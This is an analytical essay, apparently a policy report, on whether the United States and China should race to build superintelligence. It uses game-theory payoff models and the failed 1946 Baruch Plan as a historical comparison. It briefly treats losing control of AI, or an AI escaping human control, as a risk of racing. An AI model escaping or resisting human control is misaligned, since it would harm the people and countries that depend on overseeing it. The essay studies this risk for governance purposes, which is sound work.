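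Graham Allison, known for his work on wars between rising and established powers, expects fierce competition over AI but still wants rules for it. Rendall and colleagues quote his view that AI is at the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen" and that the United States can win. Yet in 2023 he and Henry Kissinger published an essay calling for AI arms control. Dodge and Hochberg, by contrast, oppose AI arms control with China at any stage.

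### Three risks of racing

Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that if the United States races, it could lose, provoke a war or lose control of the AI it built.

The risk of losing is the weakest objection to racing, because a country that declines to race can also lose. The risk matters more if American racing makes China try harder. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing at all, quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing was constructed almost entirely by "US-associated actors". If China matches each American effort, the United States will get a shorter lead than it paid for. Aschenbrenner would reply that China will come to take superintelligence seriously anyway, as AI companies make more money and their systems replace more workers. Beijing's public statements can't settle whether China is racing, since a government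 that had begun a secret program would have reason not to disclose it.

Their main complaint about war is that Aschenbrenner's plan needs so much to go right. China must not attack while the United States is building superintelligence. Afterward, Washington must be able to intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or else disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses.

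Their third objection is to the idea that a lead makes AI safer. Building a powerful system takes less time without safety work, so a race rewards whoever skips it. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials who dread falling behind might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control."

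Aschenbrenner agreed that a close race would be disastrous, which was why he wanted a long lead. But the United States can't simply choose how long its lead will be, and it might cut corners for years to get a long one. It would also have to want to use that lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has shown little concern about alignment. The superintelligence dialogue suggests somewhat more concern than they acknowledge, though comparing tests with China is a far smaller sacrifice than stopping for six months.

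### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind the race to build superintelligence but argue that they are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would let its owner overpower any other state, and governments know this, China would have to regard an American project as a threat to its existence. It would then have good reason to consider attacking the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike that it hoped would not start a nuclear war.

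They see only three reasons why China might hold back. It might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. It might not know how close the Americans were, but a project that needed enormous data centers would be very hard to hide. Or it might think it still had a good chance of winning, but then the race would have to be close, and the United States would not have the time that Aschenbrenner wanted to spend on safety.

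Theft creates a similar problem. If Chinese spies can steal the results, the United States will not stay far ahead. If they can't, China has more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman also think a decisive advantage would require AI to improve extremely fast, because rivals would otherwise see it coming and catch up or intervene. Such speed would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. If the Americans did keep control, a handful of people would hold overwhelming power over everyone else in the United States. Aschenbrenner feared a dictator with perfectly obedient robot police, but he trusted America's constitutional tradition to prevent one at home. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a rushed, secret project would leave much room for checks and balances.

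The usual reply is that even if all this is true, the United States must race because China will build superintelligence if it does not. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing makes sense. Washington thinks building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as a catastrophe, so it should build. But if inspections could bring the chance of China building it below 10 percent, Washington should hold back.

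They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it believes the other will, rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than 11 percent confident that its rival will too, because at 11 percent the expected payoff from holding back (10 × 0.11) is about the same as from racing (2 × 0.11 + 1 × 0.89).

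The result depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind and how good it is to win alone.

| Assumption | Confidence needed that the rival is holding back |
|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's figures | 11 percent |
| Being left behind counts as −10 instead of 0 | 58 percent |
| Being left behind counts as −10, and racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2 | 92 percent |
| Being left behind counts as −10, and racing alone is worth 12 | No level of confidence is enough |

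In the last row, the trust dilemma has become a Prisoner's Dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification need not be perfect therefore holds only if winning alone is much worse than mutual restraint. Someone who expects the winner to control its AI, avoid a war and remain a democracy will not accept that premise. Much of the disagreement about racing is about the value of winning alone.

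The argument about war also has a good reply. America's nuclear weapons would deter a Chinese attack on American data centers now, even if superintelligence later made China's nuclear weapons useless. China might also wait because its leaders underestimate AI or hope that the American project will fail.

But these reasons for waiting are poor reasons to make concessions. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if Chinese leaders become frightened enough to accept American terms but not frightened enough to attack. He saw this danger, writing that at first "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous," and hoped that a generous offer would make a last-minute attack unnecessary.

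### Sabotage in place of trust

In 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat to sabotage any rival that bid for dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, the weaker side's unwillingness to wait would become a source of stability. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. The three think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

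They see it as a way to stability without trust because each government only has to believe that its own bid for dominance would fail. Neither has to believe the other's promises or admit its inspectors. Suppose dominance would be worth 100 to the leading country and a sabotaged attempt would leave it 50 worse off. It should not try if it thinks sabotage has more than a two-in-three chance of working. Meanwhile, both countries could use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces and cooperate in keeping it from terrorists.

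For this to work, each government must be able to detect a bid for dominance early and distinguish it from ordinary commercial development. Katzke and Futerman's argument about data centers gives some support to the idea that early detection is possible, though they concede that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make a project harder to spot. Distinguishing it from commercial development is more difficult, because a satellite can show that a company has built an enormous data center, but not whether the company is using it to answer customers' questions or to build superintelligence.

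MAIM also assumes that a state will accept the sabotage of its project. Nuclear deterrence requires a government to carry out its threat only if someone attacks, but MAIM requires it to act first, on incomplete evidence, and possibly again each time the rival rebuilds. The rival may see each act of sabotage as the start of a war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would reliably stop a program, and they cite a critique by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney that concludes mutual sabotage "probably won't work."

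MAIM is also hard to combine with Aschenbrenner's plan. If sabotage works, the United States will never reach the point where its victory is clear and will have to negotiate while China can still stop it. If sabotage doesn't work, China has less power to stop the United States, but MAIM doesn't provide stability.

### When would the leader stop?

American officials would probably struggle to tell when they had won decisively enough to negotiate. AI capability is difficult to measure, and they would have to guess what was happening inside Chinese laboratories. Their lead might be too small to enforce the terms if they made an offer too early, but if they waited until nobody could challenge them, they would have little reason to make one.

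Bessent's reasoning gives advocates of securing a lead first no point at which to stop extending it. If China talks only because the United States is ahead, any agreement that narrows the lead also weakens Beijing's reason to keep talking. When Trump agreed to the AI incident channel in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. A president with a larger lead might be more open to limits, or might feel he had more to lose from them.

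China would also have to believe Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference, although nobody could hold the United States to it after a decisive American victory. This is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem. The United States could make the promise more believable by giving China something that Washington could not later take back. Plan A tries to do this by placing America's new data centers in Mongolia, where China could reach them, but that would give up part of the lead before the deal was secure.

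A Chinese official or adviser gave Beall some idea of how Beijing views this. When Beall remarked that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up their nuclear coordination, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Beall's proposal avoids many of these difficulties because the two countries would negotiate now, over a short list of dangers, while either could still come out ahead. But he also wants the United States to accelerate "as hard as it can," so the talks would have to limit the dangers of a race he is trying to speed up.

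## Do both governments stand to lose from the same danger?

Katzke and Futerman included the chance of catastrophe in the value they gave each outcome. Separating the two shows how likely both governments would have to think a catastrophe is before either could safely show restraint.

Suppose winning the race alone is worth 10 to a government, sharing the benefits of AI with its rival is worth 6, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −100. If neither government races, they share the benefits and there is no catastrophe. If one races, a catastrophe happens with probability q; otherwise the racer wins. If both race, a catastrophe happens with probability p; otherwise each has an even chance of winning.

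A government that races alone can expect a payoff of 10(1 − q) − 100q, or 10 − 110q. This is more than the 6 it would get from sharing only if q is below 4/110, or about 3.6 percent.

| What happens | What a government can expect | If q is 2% and p is 3% | If q is 5% and p is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 10 − 110q | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| It holds back while its rival races | −100q | −2 | −5 |
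| Both race | 5 − 105p | 1.85 | −3.4 |

When q is 2 percent and p is 3 percent, the two governments face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and expect 1.85, although both could have had 6.

When q is 5 percent and p is 8 percent, a government prefers sharing to racing alone (6 against 4.5), but if its rival races, it prefers to race too (−3.4 against −5). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither side can do better by changing course on its own. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described, also called an assurance problem. On these figures, a government should hold back if it is more than about 52 percent confident that its rival will do the same.

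### What diplomacy can do

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to hold back achieves nothing by itself, since each side gains by breaking it. Negotiators have to change the payoffs, for example by arranging inspections. If each side had more than about a 30 percent chance of detecting the other's secret race early enough to join it, neither would gain by cheating.

They could also make restraint more rewarding through a grand bargain that ties AI to trade, which an agreement on AI alone could not do. If both countries gained 2 from a trade settlement that would end as soon as either raced, restraint would be worth 8 and cheating only 7.8. But the trade gains help only if each side believes the other would give them up in response to racing.

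In the assurance problem, neither side wants to cheat, so technical talks like those Singer and Sheehan propose are much more useful. Without such talks, two governments that want restraint could still race each other out of mistrust.

Evidence about the danger can also turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into an assurance problem. If an accident convinced both governments that q was 5 percent instead of 2 percent, they would lose their reason to cheat without anyone offering a concession. A government that is already worried therefore has a strategic reason to share what it knows about accidents.

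At still higher levels of danger, a government might not need a deal. If q were 5 percent and p were 10 percent, joining a race would be worth −5.5, slightly worse than staying out, so each side should hold back whatever the other did. But if q were 2 percent and p were 8 percent, each government would want to be the only one racing and would back down if it knew the other was racing. Both would then be tempted to start early and publicly refuse to stop.

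### RAND's model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach similar conclusions with a more general model. Two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The country that builds it first receives A, and the other receives B from adopting the technology later.

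If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which represents the danger of misuse, loss of control or war.

Against a rival at the baseline pace, accelerating improves a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x. The countries are therefore in a Prisoner's Dilemma if

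(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If c is larger, they face a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable. For instance, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the left side is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so each country will accelerate unless the expected harm to it exceeds 2.

The RAND model treats the danger as the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country whose rival is accelerating will therefore always accelerate too, because it faces the danger either way. In the worked game, a second racer adds to the danger, so holding back can sometimes be the best response to a racing rival. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results would change if the danger rose with the number of racers.

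In a repeated version of the game, the two countries choose between careful development and acceleration each round until someone builds AGI. Until then, both benefit from ordinary progress in AI. Cooperation becomes easier if careful development brings greater benefits than accelerating alone, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

Suppose the advantage from accelerating exceeds the danger by 1. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, careful development needs to earn only about 0.11 more per round than accelerating to keep both countries cautious. If the chance is 50 percent, it needs to earn 1 more. An agreement would therefore be hardest to keep just before AGI arrived. It is also unclear why careful development would earn more, since AI companies usually make money by releasing stronger models, although a public backlash against accidents might make accelerating less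 profitable.

A threat to retaliate can also help. Each country could promise to accelerate permanently if the other did. This could keep both cautious as long as AGI was unlikely in any one round and both were better off under mutual caution than under mutual acceleration. But a country can retaliate only if it detects that the other has accelerated.

A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), adds the possibility of attacking the other side's program. It finds that cooperation between the United States and China would produce the most economic growth, but that in a single round the dominant outcome is for each to sabotage the other. This is much less reassuring than the view of MAIM's supporters, who hope that the threat of sabotage alone will be enough.

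### When only one government sees the danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same benefits and risks, and they list this assumption among their model's limitations. It may be the most important one.

Suppose the true probabilities are 5 and 8 percent. Beijing knows this, but Washington believes they are 2 and 3 percent, so it will race whatever Beijing does. Although both countries face the same danger, only Beijing would sign a treaty to avoid it. Beijing would prefer mutual restraint, but it can see that Washington will race, so it races too. Each government's expected value is then −3.4, although Washington believes its own is 1.85.

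The same thing could happen if both governments knew the true figures but each thought the other was complacent. Each government therefore has to be afraid and know that the other is too, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize "common knowledge" of the risks.

Fear also affects which terms a government will accept. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states would worry less about their sovereignty if they believed more strongly in the danger. He compares this to the Cuban missile crisis, which John F. Kennedy reportedly thought had at least a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war. Finke thinks beliefs like this helped persuade governments to let international inspectors into their nuclear facilities, which gave outsiders more control than any earlier voluntary agreement had.

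Finke assumes that governments negotiating limits on AI would fear it about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He notes that leading AI figures from the United States and China signed a 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." The statement is good evidence that some scientists in both countries fear extinction from AI, but weaker evidence that their governments do, since neither government signed it.

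### What China seems to believe

There is less public evidence about how Xi Jinping and his advisers view extreme risks from AI than about how Chinese researchers do. Some of those researchers already test models for such risks. The Communist Party groups AI safety with the safety of food and medicines, which suggests that its leaders see AI as a hazard they can manage. A government with that view could still want a hotline for accidents, but it would probably not forgo the most powerful AI systems.

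China's leaders may also want something other than superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China focuses more on spreading AI through its economy, while the United States focuses on building the most advanced models. If most of the value comes from adoption, a country loses less by arriving second. In the example above, raising B from 2 to 8 would lower the danger needed to discourage acceleration from 2 to 0.5. In *Two Loops* (2026), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also describes "divergent national strategies" behind the competition, although it expects the contest to shape the global balance of power for decades.

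Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues, partly by pointing to who benefits, that Americans invented the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, who agree, observe that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for example, has called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals." They compare this to earlier episodes in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. They also see little of the secrecy that surrounded the race to build nuclear weapons.

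The behavior of Chinese companies supports them on this last point. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, one of the strongest models in the world, and planned to let anyone download and run it, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A government would be unlikely to allow this if it were trying to dominate the world with AI, or if it feared an imminent catastrophe.

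Contrary evidence shows that Chinese developers are trying to catch up with the leading American models. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. In June 2026 the founder of Zhipu AI predicted that a Chinese model could match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by the end of the year. Elon Musk thought it would take until early 2027, Shen reports in *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic’s Fable 5?*.

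China's much lower private investment in AI, though, suggests that it is trying to match American products rather than gain a decisive military advantage. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web (2026). Those figures exclude state spending, including any secret government program.

Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that there is little evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence. But commercial competition can also speed up the development of dangerous systems, whatever the government intends.

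### How far Washington accepts the danger

American officials seem most worried about cyberattacks. In 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said, as quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

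That June, the Trump administration was debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of worries about safety and national security. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) also reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. If U.S. officials cannot agree on how to measure the danger, they will have trouble agreeing with Beijing on how large it is.

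The administration has shown fewer signs that it fears losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a September 2026 New York Times report that Trump thought the country needed only a smart president to rein it in. In early 2025 the administration targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, including most of the government's AI staff. The superintelligence talks and the White House's August 2026 strategy suggest somewhat more concern.

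Washington could believe that loss of control is possible and still race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red," which treated defeat as worse than the risk of nuclear war. In the worked game, the amount of risk the United States should take depends heavily on how bad it considers losing. Suppose China's race alone carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. If losing counts as 0, the United States should join only if the total chance would stay below about 9.5 percent. If losing counts as −50, half as bad as the catastrophe, it should join even if the total chance would reach 40 percent.

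Mutual restraint would still be the best outcome for an American government that felt this way. But with q at 5 percent and p at 8 percent, the government would have to be about 95 percent confident that China was holding back, instead of 52 percent. To reach a deal with such a government, Beijing would have to make losing look less terrible and cheating look less likely.

### How far ahead is the United States?

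Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests, with data up to December 2025.

In April 2026, the US government's testing center judged DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind American models. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat the best American models in one ranking of coding ability, and some observers thought the American lead had disappeared. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, was less surprised, because a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index put the model exactly on the existing Chinese trend. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the gap could reach nine months.

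Chinese state media describe a much closer contest. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. But a gap of a few percent can also be a lag of several months. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best models anyone can download scored 8 points below the best closed models on its index. Top scores were then around 160, so the gap was about 5 percent, equivalent to four months of progress.

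The main reason to expect the American lead to last is computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

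A seven-month lead is much shorter than the two years Aschenbrenner wanted. After a six-month pause for safety work, the United States would be only one month ahead if China kept up its pace. But China might slow down too, as Kokotajlo expects. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that some Chinese progress comes from smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The lead that would remain during a pause is therefore the one that matters, and nobody has measured it.

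A lead could also make restraint easier if both sides were frightened enough. Suppose the United States would win three races in four, with q still at 5 percent and p at 8 percent. Joining a race would then be worth −5.7 to China, compared with −5 for staying out. China would do better to hold back even if the United States raced, and the United States would still rather share than race alone.

It would do so only if Beijing agreed that it was behind. On these figures, China should join a race if it thinks its chance of winning is more than about one in three, and a government that believed it trailed by only 3 percent might well think so. A long lead could also make Washington less interested in sharing. With q at 2 percent and p at 3 percent, a government that put its chance of winning at 90 percent would value a race at 5.7, almost as much as the 6 it would get from restraint.

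### Relative gains

So far, we have assumed that each government cares only about its own results. A government that fears its rival will also dislike seeing the rival gain. Suppose it subtracts half of the rival's gain from its own, but takes no comfort in the rival's losses if a catastrophe ruins both. Sharing is then worth 3 to it instead of 6, so it will be willing to race alone at higher levels of danger.

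| How much of the rival's gain it subtracts | It prefers racing alone to sharing if q is below | The same, if winning alone is worth 30 instead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 18.5% |
| Half | 6.4% | 20.8% |
| All | 9.1% | 23.1% |

When q is 5 percent, subtracting half of the rival's gain is enough to turn the assurance problem back into a Prisoner's Dilemma. But above 9.1 percent, even a government that treats every Chinese gain as an equal American loss should prefer sharing to racing alone. Rivalry matters less as the danger grows because Americans have to survive to benefit from an advantage over China.

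More powerful AI would probably increase the prize along with the danger. If winning alone is worth 30, a government that cares nothing about its rival's gains will still race alone at any level of danger below 18.5 percent. News of a breakthrough could therefore make both governments more afraid and more eager to race. They would move closer to a deal only if their estimate of the danger rose faster than their estimate of the prize.

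The two governments are least likely to face this problem when the danger comes from criminals or terrorists, since neither gains much advantage over the other if a gang uses AI to shut down banks in both countries.

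## The failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control, 1945–1949

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over whether to put the most dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international authority, but they failed to reach an agreement. Many scientists and officials in the West thought an atomic arms race could destroy every country that took part. The talks covered only armaments, not the two countries' other disputes. They are the closest historical test of whether a new shared danger can by itself bring rivals to a sweeping agreement.

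In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt to tell Moscow about the bomb and start negotiating before an arms race began. Bohr thought the meeting had gone well, but Roosevelt came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). International control won much wider support after Hiroshima. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders declared that there was no adequate defense against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. A month later Stalin agreed to create a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

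### Ownership in place of inspection

To prepare the American position, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company, chaired the group, which also included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three business executives. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), now known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues recalled that they had disagreed widely at first and had expected only to list alternatives. After a month of study, they agreed on the essentials of a plan.

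The consultants started from the fact that a reactor built for electric power also makes plutonium, which can be used in bombs. If governments ran such reactors and merely promised not to misuse them, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended. The consultants concluded that no system of inspection could provide reasonable security under that arrangement.

The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium and run every plant that made dangerous material. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they planned to do with the ore. Inspectors would therefore only have to find the mine, which the consultants called a "red light" in a passage reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

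The Authority would also do research, including on atomic explosives. The consultants feared that an agency that only policed would fall behind the science, miss new ways of making bombs and fail to attract good scientists. They wanted to spread the Authority's plants around the world so that no country would be left with most of them if the system collapsed.

Part of the plan depended on "denaturing" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope of the same element. The consultants hoped this would make the fuel very hard to use in bombs but leave it fit for power stations. Other scientists soon called the idea impractical, and they were right.

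The consultants left the timetable to negotiation. They did not ask the United States to stop making bombs at the start, and they let it release its secrets in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a capable rival's five-year program by up to a year. In their discussion of the transition, also reprinted by the Atomic Archive, the consultants reassured Americans that the existing plants would stay in the United States for now. They added that the country would still be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down, a conclusion Moscow could also draw.

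### What Baruch changed, and what Moscow proposed

Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and revised the plan before presenting it to the UN commission on June 14, 1946. Andrei Gromyko replied with a Soviet proposal five days later.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
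| Dangerous facilities | The Authority owns and runs them, along with all uranium mines | The Authority owns or manages them, but private companies keep more of the mining and refining | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Production stops at some stage, which negotiators would choose | Production stops, and existing bombs go, only after controls are working | Washington destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
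| Punishment | Left open | Swift penalties that no great power can veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws, and the veto remains |

The loudest argument was over the veto, which lets any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council block its decisions. Baruch wanted no veto over punishing violations because he thought there would be no time for debate after one. In the speech reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. But critics, including Acheson, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Council's permission. By then, Baruch had told the American public so often that removing the veto was vital that he had little room to compromise.

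The order of the steps mattered much more. Baruch, like the consultants, wanted the Authority to begin by surveying the world's uranium. Moscow would therefore have revealed its mines while the United States still had its bombs and was free to make more. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Washington was asking it to reveal both before deciding whether to continue with the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto," because the Americans could have withdrawn partway through and lost little.

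Gromyko's timetable shifted the risk to the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs within three months, long before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building its own. Acheson's committee had already rejected this approach because it saw little hope in an agency that could only police a promise to outlaw the bomb. The commitment problem was severe because each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step.

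By the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating mainly for propaganda, and historians think Moscow was doing the same. On December 31 the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Moscow's stated reason was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history. Because Moscow could veto the plan in the Security Council, it had no chance of adoption by early 1947, though token debate continued into 1948.

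In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The United States responded by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. There were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

### Why the negotiations failed

Stalin launched a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, examines cables from Stalin's archive. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved.

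This could be read as a real concession, but Holloway is more cautious, because a government that wanted only to embarrass the Americans would also have needed a reasonable-sounding alternative. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building the bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." His recollection is late, but the date of the Soviet crash program supports it. His account also makes it hard to separate Soviet determination to build the bomb from the American monopoly, since each government had reason to expect the other to keep or build atomic weapons.

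American officials were in no hurry to give up the monopoly because they thought it would last. Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union needed twenty years to build a bomb, and he persuaded Truman. He was counting on a secret effort to buy up the world's good uranium. In September 1944, two science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that a rival could catch up within four years, which turned out to be almost exactly right. The monopoly Baruch was protecting ended little more than three years after he spoke.

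A better forecast might have made Washington more generous, but probably not generous enough. American troops were going home, and officials thought they needed the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, so they were very unlikely to have destroyed it first, as Gromyko asked.

*Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, a 2025 RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues, puts more weight on the unfairness of the offer. According to Hatz's summary of the study in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Moscow refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. That was a reasonable reading of Baruch's timetable. But if Gromyko was right about Stalin, a fairer timetable would have failed too, and so would the original Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

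Quarrels over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran made each side trust the other less, as did the exposure of a Soviet spy ring in early 1946. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war until September 1945, had considered linking these disputes to the bomb. At first he wanted Moscow to liberalize its rule at home in return for atomic information. In June 1945 he suggested that the terms might include a settlement in Eastern Europe. By September he had dropped the idea, because he thought Moscow would never accept such terms and because the bomb now worried him more.

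Supporters of a grand bargain can therefore cite 1946 as evidence that a shared danger is not enough to produce agreement, but it doesn't show that a bargain would have worked. Nobody offered one, and Stimson, who had considered the idea longest, expected a refusal.

Inspection also posed a military risk to the Soviet Union, because inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would have learned where to bomb. American planners knew so little about the country that they had great trouble choosing targets, and some prominent people in the West wanted to attack before it had the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic strikes on its atomic plants. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually close to pacifism, called for the United States to threaten war.

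Inspectors would also have revealed how few bombs the United States had. In January 1946 one group of military planners assumed the country had 196 when it had about seven. The small stockpile is one reason the United States never attacked the Soviet Union. Other reasons were that the public was tired of war and that the Red Army would probably have overrun Europe in response.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined," meaning that it had more than enough causes. This seems right, although they warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Stalin's determination to build a bomb and America's refusal to disarm first were probably each sufficient, but the dispute over the veto, which took up much of the negotiators' time, probably was not.

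### Which conditions have changed

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have saved the plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union content to be the junior power, fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, equal military strength, leaders far more worried about an arms race, or successful American coercion. Coercion is hardly an option against China, which has nuclear weapons.

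Leaders in 1946 were less afraid than the speeches suggest. Stalin does not seem to have been very afraid of the bomb or of an arms race. Most American policymakers looked no more than about ten years ahead and expected the United States to keep its lead. The negotiations are therefore little evidence of what two frightened governments would do. They do show that scientists and much of the public can be alarmed without their leaders being alarmed enough to take risks for an agreement.

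Much the same is true of AI today, and there has been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima to persuade doubters. But a bomb mainly threatened the enemies of the country that owned it, while an AI system that escaped human control could harm the country that built it. An American president who believed this would have a reason for restraint that Truman lacked.

The United States and China are also much closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons. Each side could therefore give up something similar at the same time, which was impossible when only the United States had bombs. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the superpowers could agree on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other. They see no similar basis for an AI agreement until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean.

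China shows no sign of accepting junior status, and the conflict over Taiwan is at least as hard to settle as the conflicts of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that the great powers' interests were less opposed than Truman's and Stalin's had been, and that they knew more about each other. They still do know more about each other, but the claim about their interests looks weaker since Washington imposed its chip controls.

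The consultants' central idea may suit AI chips better than it suited uranium. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds that each sensitive good on the main nuclear export control list has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. If the two governments licensed every large data center, an unlicensed one would be a warning, as an unauthorized mine would have been, even without proof that its owner was building superintelligence. MIRI's draft treaty treats large stocks of chips outside monitored facilities the same way.

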